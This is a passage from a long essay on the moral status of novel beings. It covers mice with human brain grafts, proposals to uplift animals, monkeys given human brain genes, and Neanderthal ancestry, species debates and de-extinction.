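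Stanford's committees approved the study, and the researchers voluntarily added the external board on which Farahany served. The cell donors had specifically agreed to transplants into animals. Farahany and Seth want outside review to be required at set points, such as when a graft grows older than any before it, when researchers choose a new host species, or when an animal shows abilities unusual for its species. They also propose a standard public record for each experiment, similar to the "system cards" that AI companies publish with new models. Researchers who want to use pigs or monkeys would have to show what they could learn from them that they could not learn from mice.

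### One decision, judged in three ways

Suppose a university committee receives a proposal to repeat the 2026 experiment and keep the mice alive until the human cells are a year old.

If the committee judges by species, it will apply its usual rules for mice and approve the extension. On the lineage view, the animals are mice because their parents are mice. The reproductive concept gives the same answer, because the human cells are in their brains and cannot become sperm or eggs, so any pups would be ordinary mice. Even on the cluster account, they count as mice because they have nearly all the traits of a mouse.

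The species classification is correct, but it would still be correct if the year-old mice could plan for the future and understand speech, so a committee that looked only at species would not notice the change it was supposed to guard against.

Judging by cell count takes the human tissue into account, but the result depends on what the committee counts. An ordinary mouse brain has about 71 million neurons. If 14 million are removed and 4 million human ones are added, the total is 61 million, of which 6.6 per cent are human, and the experiment passes under a limit of 30 per cent. If the committee instead counts cortical tissue by volume, the figure for the same mouse is 91.9 per cent and the experiment fails.

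The cortical figure is probably more relevant, because most theories closely connect the cortex with thought. But a high share of immature, disorganised tissue may do very little, while the human glial cells in the 2013 study improved learning without replacing the cortex. Researchers can estimate a count of human cells in advance, so it is useful for deciding when to look more closely, but it cannot measure moral status.

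To judge the mice by their capacities, the committee would have to look at the table of behaviour. The mice remember a maze about as well as ordinary mice, learn some associations badly, and show possible signs of anxiety. None of this gives them a higher status than other mice, so there is no case yet for treating them as persons. The possible anxiety is a reason for better welfare checks, because anxiety matters as much in these mice as in any others. The proposal would take the graft to twice the age that anyone has studied, so the existing results provide little evidence about the second six months.

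The committee could therefore approve the work in stages. It might allow the cells to reach eight months, then require tests before the work continues. Farahany and Seth suggest checking whether the brain reacts when a long pattern of stimuli changes, and whether the animal can keep building new associations on old ones. Neither test can prove that an animal is conscious, and researchers can get the evidence only by making the animals. The committee therefore has good reason to proceed in small steps and to write down the criteria for stopping beforehand.

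The committee would also have to decide what happens to the animals when an experiment stops. Researchers usually kill them. This is a reasonable way to spare mice further pain, but it would be a terrible response to finding that one of them had become a person. Under Streiffer's condition, the committee should refuse any stage that might plausibly produce such an animal unless someone has already agreed to keep it alive, house it properly and stop experimenting on it.

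## Raising animals to human intelligence, from 2008

Some writers think people may one day have a duty to create animals with the mind of a person, an outcome that review committees treat as an accident to avoid. *Uplift* means raising a non-human animal to something like human intelligence by biological or technical means, and its supporters want it for the animals' own sake.

### From Sirius to a moral proposal

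In *What is "Uplift?"*, the Canadian futurist George Dvorsky (2009) traces the idea to fiction. He lists H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896) and Olaf Stapledon's *Sirius* (1944) as early classics, and David Brin's Uplift novels as the main modern treatment. In Stapledon's novel, a scientist gives a sheepdog named Sirius a mind as good as a human's. Sirius grows up with the scientist's daughter and loves music, but he has no hands and there is nobody else like him.

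In Brin's novels, humans have uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins. Vice's *If we can make animals smarter should we* reports that transhumanists, who want technology to take humans beyond their biological limits, like to cite these books because in them humans and uplifted animals live as equals. Elsewhere in Brin's galaxy, however, an uplifted species normally has to serve its makers for 100,000 years.

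In *All Together Now*, Dvorsky (2006) turned uplift into a moral proposal. He adapted a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. Rawls thought that people behind this "veil of ignorance" would choose cautiously and make the worst position as good as possible. They would share out *primary goods*, such as liberty and opportunity, which people need whatever they want to do with their lives.

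Rawls had humans in mind, but Dvorsky thinks the veil of ignorance should also hide a person's species. He argues that people who might turn out to be an ape, an elephant or a dolphin in an advanced human civilisation would see that as the worst outcome, so they would want other species to have uplift technology too. He thinks animals have lost a "species lottery", much as some people lose the genetic one, and that it would be unjust to deny them uplift.

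Critics reply that Rawls's method calls for a world in which humans can be happy as humans and animals as animals. Dvorsky answers that animals excluded from society lack goods that a just life requires. But an ordinary dolphin seems to have no use for a vote or an education, so uplift would create the need for these goods before meeting it.

Caution also seems to count against uplift. A cautious person behind the veil would want to get rid of cages first, because they might turn out to be a caged hen, which is much worse than being a wild elephant. They might also turn out to be one of the animals used in early uplift experiments. These would often fail, and the animals in failed experiments could end up worse off than any animal left alone.

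Dvorsky also presents uplift as a continuation of human history, in which advanced societies draw others along with them. One of his examples is the European colonisation of the Americas, including forced schooling, though he admits it was traumatic. The comparison weakens his case, because the people of the Americas already had minds like the colonists', and their history is better evidence of how powerful groups treat people they decide to improve.

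### The comparison with a child

Another argument for uplift starts from human enhancement. Some philosophers think parents ought to use a safe treatment if it could improve their child's memory and reasoning. In *Should We Enhance Animals?*, Chan (2009) argues that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, enhancing animals can be one too.

Chan judges a change by the animal's own interests. Laying more eggs makes a hen worth more to the farmer, but it enhances her only if her own life goes better. Bateman and colleagues, in *Inquiring into Animal Enhancement*, likewise find the claim that people are enhancing animals extremely ambiguous, because so much of the work serves third parties' goals. Shriver (2021), in *The Welfarist Account of Disenhancement as Applied to Nonhuman Animals*, proposes defining enhancement and disenhancement by their effects on an animal's welfare. On that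 definition, extra intelligence that made a chimpanzee miserable would be a disenhancement.

Chan's conclusion is conditional, so anyone who denies that we have a duty to enhance children can accept it without accepting a duty to enhance chimpanzees. For everyone else, it rules out the claim that a treatment is good for the child but not for the chimpanzee simply because the chimpanzee is not human.

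Other differences between them still matter. A vaccine against Ebola would help a chimpanzee for the same reason as a child, since the disease can kill both. Better reasoning would matter more to the child, who grows up among people who talk, read and make plans together, and who misses a great deal if she cannot follow them. A chimpanzee in a forest who could do algebra would have nobody to discuss it with and no use for it. The same test therefore gives different results for the two, even though species does not matter in itself.

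Humans could also give the chimpanzee a school, friends and a job. Intelligence would then be much more useful to it, but humans would have to compare its whole new life, not just its intelligence, with the life it would otherwise have had.

### What the animal might lose

In *Animal Selves and the Good*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that some animals can seem more important than others even though they are not, and explains this through the connection between having a self and having a good. If what is good for a creature depends on what it can care about, a chimpanzee's life is no poorer than ours for containing no books. Supporters of uplift can reply that a three-year-old doesn't miss books either. But no one has to change the child's brain for her to grow into someone who would miss them.

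First Things' *Now Transhumanists Want to Control Animal Evolution* (2012) asks how uplift would benefit the animals, and whether anyone really intends to treat countless millions of them. It also discusses James Hughes, who runs a transhumanist think tank and thinks the risks to the animals may be worth it in the long run. But the animals that took those risks would mostly not be the ones that benefited. Hughes also told Vice that humans may have obligations to help neighbouring species out of their "custodial relationship" with us. But people could release many captive animals, or move them to sanctuaries, without making them more intelligent.

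Uplift could also end an animal's existing way of life. Chimpanzees spend much of their time foraging, grooming and keeping track of their allies, and a chimpanzee with an adult human's mind might soon find this dull. If the change were heritable and spread far enough, ordinary chimpanzees would eventually disappear. Dvorsky denies that he wants to turn animals into humans and says he values intelligence instead. That fairly answers the charge that he favours the human form, but the chimpanzees' way of life would still be lost.

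He concedes that an uplifted animal would in effect be a new person, but thinks it would still have a continuous sense of self if it kept its memories, as an adult does who remembers her childhood. This might be true of an adult ape whose mind improved over several years. But scientists who add human genes to animals do it at the start of development, when there are no memories to keep. If breeders selectively bred cleverer apes instead, the offspring would be different individuals from those that would otherwise have been born, so the breeders could not claim to have improved any of their lives.

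### Consent and the makers' power

No animal can consent to uplift in advance, because it cannot understand what people are offering. Dvorsky compares deciding for an animal to deciding for a young child, and he uses the veil of ignorance again to infer what the animals would choose. He argues that if rational beings who might turn out to be apes would want uplift, we may assume that apes consent. This adds nothing to his first argument and is open to the same doubts.

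He also suggests "uplift sampling", in which scientists would uplift a few animals and ask them whether the change was worth it. Their answers would be useful, especially if they said no. But the first animals would have had no choice, and if scientists had altered them as embryos, they would know little more than we do about life as an ordinary chimpanzee.

Dvorsky himself gives a better example of consent. In May 2006, nearly 80 members of the Nukak, a nomadic people, left the Colombian jungle and asked to join the society outside. They wanted to try a different way of life and were able to say so.

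An uplifted animal might also be very lonely, like Sirius. Arnason (2021), in *The Moral Status of Cognitively Enhanced Monkeys and Other Novel Beings*, warns that such animals could become outcasts among both humans and their own species, and could suffer from understanding their position too well. Making several would help with the loneliness, but would also bring more animals into a life that might turn out badly.

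People who raised animals to human intelligence would have enormous power over them. Dvorsky worries that companies might design animals for manual labour, dangerous jobs or the sex trade, and leave out any abilities that would let the animals object. He calls these animals "happy slaves" and wants the law to forbid making them.

Welfare alone doesn't easily explain what is wrong here, because a contented servant might be happier than a clever, lonely chimpanzee. One explanation is that a being able to direct its own life has an interest in doing so, even if its makers designed it not to mind serving. If they removed that ability, the objection must be to their conduct in building a mind to suit their own purposes.

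### What people would owe an uplifted chimpanzee

Suppose a company has nevertheless produced a chimpanzee, Ada, who can converse in sign language, plan for next year and understand what a laboratory is.

Arnason argues that a particular mental ability gives a being an interest, and that this interest is the basis for a right. Ada knows that she has a future, so she has an interest in staying alive. She can choose how to spend that future, so she has an interest in not living in a cage. She can also understand an experiment, which is a good reason to require her consent before anyone experiments on her.

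Arnason thinks that making a monkey's brain more like a human's raises no special problem about moral status until the monkey becomes self-conscious in the way that makes it a person. He accepts that the monkey might suffer more before then, which would be a separate reason not to alter its brain.

Savulescu, who criticised Williams's defence of human loyalty, thinks the makers take on further duties. In BBC Science Focus' *Monkeys with human brain genes*, he says that anyone who improves an animal's intelligence or social abilities must let the animal develop those abilities and make sure that they do not cause it to suffer. Ada would need teaching, company and something worth doing, and releasing her into a forest would probably be cruel.

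Her owner might answer that she is a chimpanzee and that chimpanzees are property. She is a chimpanzee, because her parents were, but that has no bearing on what she would lose by dying or by spending her life in a cage. Her species is also no evidence that she has a simple mind, since she can tell him what she thinks. If he says that moral status depends on what is normal for a species, he must explain why the Superchimp should count for less than a child with the same mind. Loyalty to humanity might allow him to rescue a human before Ada, but neither that loyalty nor having created her would make her his property.

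He would probably do better in court, since some judges have limited habeas corpus to human beings. This is a good reason to adopt Dvorsky's proposal that the law recognise non-human legal persons. If the law did so before anyone attempted uplift, Ada would not begin life as somebody's property.

### Equal status or status by degrees

If Ada's mind is as good as an adult human's, she has full moral status on every view on which all persons have it. The moral status of animals that scientists have only partly uplifted is harder to determine. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most people would allow surgeons to kill an adult chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human. Nobody proposes killing humans with severe cognitive disabilities for their organs.

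If moral status rises by degrees, killing an ordinary chimpanzee for its organs is easier to justify than killing one with the mind of a three-year-old child, and killing one with the mind of a ten-year-old is harder still to justify. This graded view suits uplift well, because uplift would probably happen through many small improvements.

But if status keeps rising with intelligence, scientists could raise a chimpanzee's intelligence past the human level until it outranks its keeper. By the surgeons' reasoning, it might then be permissible to kill the keeper to save the chimpanzee. Most people would not accept this, and they can avoid it by putting a ceiling on status, as with Dawkins's chain of mothers. Ada would then be her keeper's equal, however clever either of them was.

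The chimpanzee with the mind of a three-year-old would fall below the ceiling, as would a human adult with a similar mind. Anyone who protects the human because of kinship would then have to decide whether scientists owe similar care to a chimpanzee whose mind they have deliberately made more human.

### Human genes in monkeys and mice

Nobody has uplifted an animal. Scientists have put single human genes into monkeys and mice, mainly to learn how the human brain evolved. (The mice that Cara (2026), in *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before*, describes received human cells instead.)

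The gene *MCPH1* is important for brain growth, and people with a damaged copy can have a very small brain. *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes 11 rhesus monkeys with added human copies of the gene. Of the first eight, two died before birth and one died at 76 days, leaving five. The last three were the offspring of one of the males, and the researchers killed them as fetuses to study their brains.

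The altered monkeys' brains matured more slowly than those of ordinary monkeys, as human brains do. The volume of grey matter in the cortex peaked 164 days later on average. In a test of memory for the colour and shape of an image over up to 32 seconds, the altered monkeys made fewer mistakes and reacted faster. Their brains did not end up larger, and four of them did not differ from four ordinary monkeys on nine measures of general behaviour, such as feeding, sleep and grooming. The memory result is preliminary because the number of animals was so small.

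Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, found a similar delay in long-tailed macaques with *SRGAP2C*, a gene that arose in human ancestors about 2.4 million years ago. They produced 15 altered monkeys, of which eight were born alive, and later killed four of the eight to examine their brains. The altered monkeys were better at planning and carrying out movements.

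Another gene, *ARHGAP11B*, did make monkeys' brains larger. MPI-CBG's *Human brain size gene triggers bigger brain in monkeys* (2020) reports that German and Japanese researchers added it to marmosets. In the altered fetuses, the neocortex, the part of the brain most closely linked to reasoning, was larger and thicker than normal and had a folded surface. The team examined the fetuses 50 days before they were due, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.

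Wieland Huttner, who led the study, said the researchers deliberately stopped there because they could not foresee the effects after birth. He also thought it ethically problematic to establish a line of monkeys that would pass the gene on. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* describes earlier work in which mice with the same gene kept a larger neocortex as adults and had better cognitive abilities.

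In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (2025), Tajima, Vargas and colleagues changed one amino acid in a mouse protein to the version found in modern humans. They compared the calls of 41 altered pups with those of 40 ordinary ones, and the courtship calls of 13 adult males from each group. The altered pups made fewer calls with sudden jumps in pitch. Some of the altered adults' calls were lower-pitched, and their highest complex calls varied more in pitch.

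The number of calls, motor skill, spatial memory and brain size relative to body weight did not change significantly. Mother mice showed no preference between recordings of altered and ordinary pups. Neanderthals had the same version of this protein as ordinary mice, and so did six of the 650,058 modern human sequences the researchers checked, so having the usual modern human version can't be what makes someone human.

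The most recent experiment was limited to embryonic brain tissue. Primatology.net's *A 310-Base-Pair Switch in Primate Brain Evolution* (2026) reports that researchers put the human version of the *DACH1* gene into embryonic mouse brains and filmed the cells dividing for 48 hours. Of 192 new cells, 28 (14.6 per cent) became a type of stem cell linked to the growth of large primate brains, compared with 5 of 120 (4.2 per cent) in control brains.

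None of these animals is close to being a person. The best result in a living monkey is a somewhat better memory for a coloured shape over half a minute. Ordinary chimpanzees can do far more than that, and whether even they are persons is disputed. In *After many a summer dies the swan*, Wu (2019) asks how many genes one would have to replace before a chimpanzee could ride the subway without causing a panic. Nobody knows, because tens of millions of the three billion letters in human DNA differ from a chimpanzee's, and counting the differences does not show which ones matter.

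The British philosopher Thomas Baldwin has proposed stopping long before that point. *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* describes his "Great Ape Test", under which researchers should hold off if modified monkeys begin to acquire abilities like those of chimpanzees. Dvorsky disagrees, although he shares the concern about abuse. No monkey has come close to failing the test. But anyone who wanted to turn monkeys into persons would have to go beyond the limit it sets, and would probably have to make many animals intelligent enough to suffer from life in a laboratory but not to argue for their release.

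## Neanderthals and other extinct hominins, from 2010

Our ancestors once shared the planet with other hominins whose minds were probably much like their own. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Since 2010, geneticists have known that Neanderthals had children with our ancestors and that many living people descend from those children.

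### What the genome changed

Before 2010, geneticists could read only the Neanderthals' mitochondrial DNA, a small, separate set of genes that children inherit from their mothers. No living person is known to have the Neanderthal version, which suggested that Neanderthals and modern humans had not interbred. This evidence was not conclusive, because a line of mitochondrial DNA can die out by chance, as *A question of scale* points out.

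In May 2010, Svante Pääbo's team at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig published a draft of about 60 per cent of the Neanderthal genome, pieced together from three bones found in a Croatian cave. The team compared it with the genomes of five living people and found that Neanderthals shared more genetic variants with Europeans and Asians than with Africans. If Neanderthals had died out without interbreeding, they should have been equally close to everyone alive. According to Scientific American's *Neandertal Genome Study Reveals That We Have a Little Caveman in Us*, Pääbo first took the result for a statistical fluke, and his colleague David Reich said the team had started with a very strong bias against the idea of interbreeding.

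Reich told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that 1 to 4 per cent of non-African genomes came from Neanderthals. The current estimate is 2 to 3 per cent, according to Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*. They studied the genomes of seven people who lived in Germany and Czechia about 45,000 years ago. Inherited stretches of Neanderthal DNA break into shorter pieces over the generations, so their length shows roughly when the mixing happened. Sümer and colleagues dated the episode that all non-Africans share to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago.

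These percentages measure ancestry, not similarity. Nearly all human DNA matches Neanderthal DNA. For comparison, people get about 3 per cent of their DNA from each great-great-great-grandparent.

Other interbreeding left few or no descendants today. A man who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor fewer than 20 generations back, but his people contributed little or nothing to later populations. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026) examined ten of the last Neanderthals and found no sign of recent modern human ancestors, although modern humans had already reached Europe. *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* (2026) reports that Neanderthals got about 5 per cent of their ancestry from relatives of modern humans much earlier, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago.

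Geneticists discovered another group, the Denisovans, by analysing DNA in bone fragments from Denisova Cave in Siberia. *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* (2016) puts Denisovan ancestry at 4 to 6 per cent in New Guineans and Aboriginal Australians and about 0.2 per cent across eastern Eurasia. Nobody knew what a Denisovan's face looked like until 2025, when researchers led by Qiaomei Fu used proteins and mitochondrial DNA to link a skull from Harbin in China to the group. The skull is at least 146,000 years old.

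Denisova Cave also contained a bone fragment from a girl known as Denisova 11. Slon (2018) showed in *The genome of the offspring of a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father* that her parents came from different groups. She died at about 13, some 90,000 years ago, according to Charuchandra's *Girl Had a Denisovan Dad and Neanderthal Mom*. Her father had some Neanderthal ancestry himself. Geneticists have sequenced very few individuals from these groups, so finding a child of mixed parentage among them suggests that mixing was common when the groups met. She was a hybrid in the strict sense only if her parents belonged to different species.

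### One species or two

The geologist William King introduced the name *Homo neanderthalensis* in 1864, and specialists still disagree about whether Neanderthals were a separate species.

If species are populations that can interbreed, Neanderthals seem to be *Homo sapiens*. Jerry Coyne, who opposed Barash's plan for a human–chimpanzee hybrid, defends this view in *Neanderthals are Homo sapiens, not a different species* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026). Neanderthals and modern humans had children together in nature, and at least some of those children must have been fertile, because people today carry Neanderthal DNA. Coyne would accept calling Neanderthals a subspecies.

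But some of the hybrids may have had trouble reproducing. Commenting on Why Evolution Is True's post *Neanderthals are Homo sapiens* (2026), the biologist Greg Mayer pointed out that living people have much less Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome than elsewhere, a pattern biologists often link to reduced fertility in hybrids. Mayer still leans towards counting Neanderthals and modern humans as one species, and the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks thinks the pattern could have other causes.

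Defining species as lineages does not settle whether Neanderthals were a separate species. The evolutionary biologist David Hillis, replying to Coyne in the comments on Why Evolution Is True, says that Neanderthals and modern humans belong to one lineage because they diverged, adapted to local conditions and then merged again. He compares them to a river that splits around an island and is still one river. Coyne objects that on the lineage view any population stranded on an island would instantly become a new species. Both men count Neanderthals and modern humans as one species, but they disagree about what a species is.

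Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum interprets the same history differently. He thinks the separation of *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals took more than 400,000 years and was in its final stage when the Neanderthals died out, according to the museum's *Homo sapiens and Neanderthals were becoming reproductively isolated*. *Homo sapiens, Neanderthals and Speciation Complexity in Palaeoanthropology* (Meneganzin and Stringer, 2024) discusses the difficulty of drawing boundaries when species form gradually. Hillis's comparison with a river also works less well if one branch supplied only 2 or 3 per cent of the water downstream.

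That small share does not show that most Neanderthals died without mixing. Coyne describes a mathematical model in which 5,000 to 7,000 Neanderthals meet repeated waves of a population ten to a hundred times larger and are gradually absorbed through interbreeding. The model shows only that this could have happened. The ten late Neanderthals from northwestern Europe do not support it, but children of mixed parentage may have grown up among modern humans rather than among Neanderthals.

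Neanderthals are a separate species under the concepts based on distinctive traits. In *Are Neanderthals same species as us*, Stringer says that measurements of the skull, pelvis and tiny bones of the middle ear reliably distinguish them from us. The ear bones differ more, on average, between Neanderthals and modern humans than between chimpanzees and gorillas. He does not think interbreeding matters much, because baboons, bears, big cats and at least 16 per cent of bird species also interbreed with other species. This is a fair reply to anyone who counts polar bears and brown bears as two species but Neanderthals and modern humans as one.

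A classification by traits will probably produce more than two species. Some researchers call the Harbin skull *Homo longi*, and Stringer's family tree for the past million years grew from four species in 2003 to more than eight in 2024. The time since two populations separated does not give a clear answer either. *A Macaque Model for the Effects of Hybridization on Body Size* measures the separation between Neanderthals and modern humans in generations and finds it closer to the split between Indian and Chinese rhesus macaques, which count as one species, than to the older splits between kinds of baboon.

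The cluster account is the least decisive, because Neanderthals had most of the traits typical of humans but lacked a few, such as a high, rounded skull. Applying it also requires deciding whether behaviour counts. Stringer would leave behaviour out, because it changes quickly and can spread from one species to another.

In 2026, specialists still disagreed about whether Neanderthals were a separate species. Coyne wrote that January that most anthropologists seem to think they were, a view that he, Hillis, Hawks and Mayer reject. *Were Neanderthals and Homo sapiens ‘good species’?* concludes that the evidence of interbreeding does not yet justify merging the two. Many researchers simply say "Neanderthal", an informal name that Hawks (2025) explains is popular partly because people who disagree about the species can all use it.

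Hillis also makes the moral argument that, if Neanderthals were alive today, people would consider it insulting and racist to call them a different species. He may be right about the reaction, since nineteenth-century researchers often placed Neanderthals below living "races", which they also ranked. But the label is an insult only if belonging to another species makes someone matter less, and that doesn't follow from Stringer's measurements of ear bones. Stringer could classify a living Neanderthal as *Homo neanderthalensis* and still insist on equal rights for her.

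### What Neanderthals could do

Peeters and Zwart (2020), in *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark*, write that researchers once saw Neanderthals as brutes but now mostly regard them as people. The evidence includes complex stone tools, large cooperative hunts, planning and care for the sick. In *¿Qué les pasó a los neandertales?*, Johnson (2026) reports that scientists now credit Neanderthals with many of the sophisticated capacities of *Homo sapiens*.

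Some of these conclusions are much more secure than others. Stone tools and the bones of hunted animals survive well. Burials and cave paintings are harder to interpret, because researchers have to show that someone placed a body deliberately, or that Neanderthals rather than modern humans made a painting. The evidence for symbols includes seashells with holes and traces of pigment. Language leaves no direct trace, but Live Science's *Neanderthals could be brought back within 20 years* reports that Neanderthals' anatomy, genes and tools suggest they talked to one another, though possibly without metaphors or abstract words.

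Comparisons with early modern humans can also mislead. A reader of Coyne's website pointed out that the evidence for some kinds of behaviour is older for Neanderthals partly because such evidence survives poorly in much of Africa, where modern humans were then living.

Peeters and Zwart ask why researchers keep looking for a "human spark" that Neanderthals lacked. When another species turns out to meet a test of humanity, such as making tools, people tend to change the test. Peeters and Zwart suggest asking why anyone wants to draw a line between humans and other species. This is a good criticism of someone who chooses a test to exclude Neanderthals, but there are practical reasons to distinguish some beings from others. For example, a doctor needs to know whether a patient can understand a treatment and consent to it.

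The most contested evidence matters less for moral status than for archaeology. An adult who planned hunts with others very probably had the concept of a lasting self that Tooley required, and Warren thought a people without art could still be persons.

*Homo naledi*, a South African hominin with a brain about a third the size of ours, is a harder case. *Clades, Grades, and the Genus Problem* (2026) reports that it was also adapted for climbing and fails the usual criteria for the genus *Homo*, except perhaps tool use. Yet its discoverers have argued that it buried its dead, which other specialists dispute. In June 2026 Hawks reported on the first proteins from its remains, which show that every individual in the known sample was female. Proteins can help place the species on the family tree, but they provide almost no evidence of what these individuals thought.

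In *The humanity of a new Denisovan*, Hawks counts Neanderthals and Denisovans as *Homo sapiens* because they repeatedly interbred with our ancestors. He thinks *Homo naledi* may have behaved in quite sophisticated ways but was "not us", because it very probably did not interbreed with humans when they met. Interbreeding is a consistent criterion for classifying fossils, but it would be a bizarre test of moral status, because a *naledi* child's right to life would depend on whether her ancestors had mated with ours.

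### A Neanderthal child born today

Suppose someone finds a living cell in a Neanderthal's body in the Siberian permafrost and clones the cell, and a surrogate mother gives birth to a healthy girl called Ruth. No such cell is known, but the example lets us compare how the criteria apply to a being who is unquestionably of Neanderthal descent.

If full moral status depends on species, whether Ruth has it depends on which biologist classifies her. Coyne and Hillis would call her human and Stringer would not, although all three agree about her skull, ancestry and DNA. A hospital using this standard to decide whether to treat her like any other baby would have to take a side in a taxonomic dispute about ear bones and gene flow.

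Kinship is less sensitive to labels. Ruth's ancestors separated from ours roughly 700,000 to 800,000 years ago, and chimpanzees' ancestors did so about 6.5 million years ago, so she is a much closer relative of ours than any living animal. But basing what people owe her on how closely they are related to her would give odd results. Europeans and Asians have more Neanderthal ancestry than Africans do, and nobody should conclude that a Dane owes Ruth more than a Nigerian does.

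The view that full moral status requires purely human ancestry also has unacceptable implications for living people. If Neanderthals and Denisovans were not human, then New Guineans have several per cent non-human ancestry and most other people outside Africa have a little less. It would be monstrous to give any of them a lower status for this reason. A rule requiring at least half human ancestry would include them all, but it could give a mother full moral status and deny it to her baby. There were children with one Neanderthal parent 45,000 years ago, and some of them may have had children with Neanderthals in turn.

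Ruth can feel pain, so she has some moral status on any view that counts sentience, but sentience alone does not give her a stronger claim than many animals have. As a newborn she is not yet a person in the technical sense, and Tooley would treat her like any other newborn. Within a few years she would probably know who she was, make plans and talk, and would then have full moral status as a person. If she never mastered abstract language, that alone would not disqualify her, since she could still understand that she had a future.

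A kind-based account would protect Ruth from birth if normal Neanderthals were persons. The evidence suggests that they were, but it comes from people who died tens of thousands of years ago. If archaeologists found that modern humans had made the shells and paintings, the case for Ruth's rights as a baby would become slightly weaker, although nothing about her had changed. Liao would ask instead whether she had the genes for moral agency. Neanderthals probably had them, but nobody can confirm this because there is no list of the genes required.

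Riley (2017), in *CRISPR Creations and Human Rights*, argues that in cases like this, a central part of having human rights is the cognitive and moral ability both to benefit from a human political community and to contribute to it. She concludes that a human–chimpanzee hybrid might have this ability, and possibly a recreated Neanderthal too. Her greater hesitation about the Neanderthal seems strange, given that Neanderthals hunted together and cared for their sick.

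Ruth could benefit from a political community at once, because its laws and hospitals would protect her, but whether she could contribute would become clear only as she grew up. The same is true of every baby, and some humans with severe disabilities never contribute in this sense. Riley's criterion would exclude them if it applied to everyone. If it applied only to beings whose humanity was in doubt, Ruth would face a test because of her species that other children would not. The criterion is more useful as a sufficient condition, under which anyone who can take part in a community's life should have rights in it, whatever their ancestry.

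Until Ruth was old enough to show what she could do, it would be sensible to treat her provisionally as a person, just as the future Abbot Malotru was saved by being provisionally accepted as human. Mistakenly treating her as a person would cost some money and cause some trouble, but mistakenly denying that she was one could mean keeping a person in a laboratory.

### A child made from an edited human cell

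No living Neanderthal cells exist, so a laboratory trying to recreate a Neanderthal would have to edit the DNA of a human cell. Colossal took the same approach with grey wolf cells to make its "dire wolves", which have larger bodies, bigger teeth and paler coats than ordinary grey wolves. Two of the first three, Romulus and Remus, were born on 1 October 2024, according to Interaksyon's *‘De-extinction’ of dire wolves promotes false hope*.

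Colossal says it practises "functional de-extinction", which it defines as producing an organism that "both resembles and is genetically similar to an extinct species" (quoted in Why Evolution Is True, *Colossal Biosciences’ new and wonky concept of “de-extinction” won’t work*, 2025). This definition is based on the animal's appearance and genes, regardless of its parents.

The marine biologist Andrew Davinack and the biochemist Charlotte Daniels reject this approach in a paper in *Biology Letters*, which Nield (2026) describes in *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction*. They call the mistake "lineage-genome conflation". Their argument has three main steps:

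1. A species is a continuous population that mutation, natural selection, interbreeding and its surroundings have shaped over time.
2. Extinction ends that population, so more is lost than genetic information.
3. A rebuilt genome is at best a partial snapshot of one individual and cannot restart the population's history.

They think preserved cells or embryos are more promising because these keep some biological continuity. In 2003, for example, scientists used preserved cells to clone a Pyrenean ibex, although the clone did not survive. By this standard, Ruth has a good claim to be a Neanderthal, but one girl would not bring back the Neanderthals as a species.

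Suppose that a laboratory takes a cell from a living woman, edits its DNA to match Ruth's exactly, and clones it to produce a girl called Joan. On Davinack and Daniels's view, Joan is human by descent, because her cells come from a human and she has no Neanderthal ancestry beyond the small amount the woman may have had. If genes determine species and Neanderthals were not *Homo sapiens*, Joan is a Neanderthal. On Coyne's view, both girls are *Homo sapiens*, so the problem doesn't arise, though it would if someone could recreate *Homo naledi*.

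The lineage view seems to be better biology, since it explains why resemblance does not make an animal a member of an extinct species. But if Neanderthals were not human and full moral status requires being human, the view has an unacceptable consequence. Joan would have full moral status and Ruth would not, because of where the laboratory got the cell, even though they are genetically as alike as identical twins and could have the same thoughts and hopes.

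Judging the girls by their genes treats them alike, but leaves both worse off. The laboratory could then take a human cell that would have produced a child with full rights and edit it so that the child lacked them. The company that did the editing might even profit from the label. A critic in Live Science's *Colossal's de-extinction campaign is built on a semantic house of cards* worries that, if the US government accepts Colossal's definition, a single mutation could turn a living species into a lucrative extinct one. If the label were applied to children, their rights would depend on it too.

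The genome view also needs a threshold. Hank Greely, the Stanford law professor who advised on the human neuron mouse, told Live Science that scientists might now manage 20 to 50 changes to a cell. A child with that many changes would plainly be a human with a few Neanderthal variants. If laboratories later made thousands of changes, one edit would have to turn a human into a Neanderthal, much as one birth in Dawkins's chain of mothers would have to produce the first human. That edit might affect only the shape of the child's ear bones, which could not justify taking away her rights.

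A moral individualist would avoid these results by judging both girls by what they can feel and do. Someone who values human kinship could also accept both, since Joan has a human donor and Ruth is a close cousin.

### Whether anyone should try

The idea of recreating a Neanderthal became widely known in 2013, when the Harvard geneticist George Church discussed it with the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. He described assembling pieces of the Neanderthal genome in a human stem cell and said carrying the pregnancy would need an "extremely adventurous female human". The Conversation's *Caveman ethics?* reports that Church had apparently meant only that people should start talking about the idea.

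UnHerd reports that in April 2026 Richard Dawkins publicly asked for arguments for and against reconstructing a live Neanderthal. In his earlier piece for Edge, he had listed recreating a more distant ancestor among the developments that would change everything. His new question is more practical because much more of the technology now exists. Greely told Live Science that a baby with a wholly Neanderthal genome could probably be born within about 20 years if people really wanted it, though he doubts that anyone will do it.

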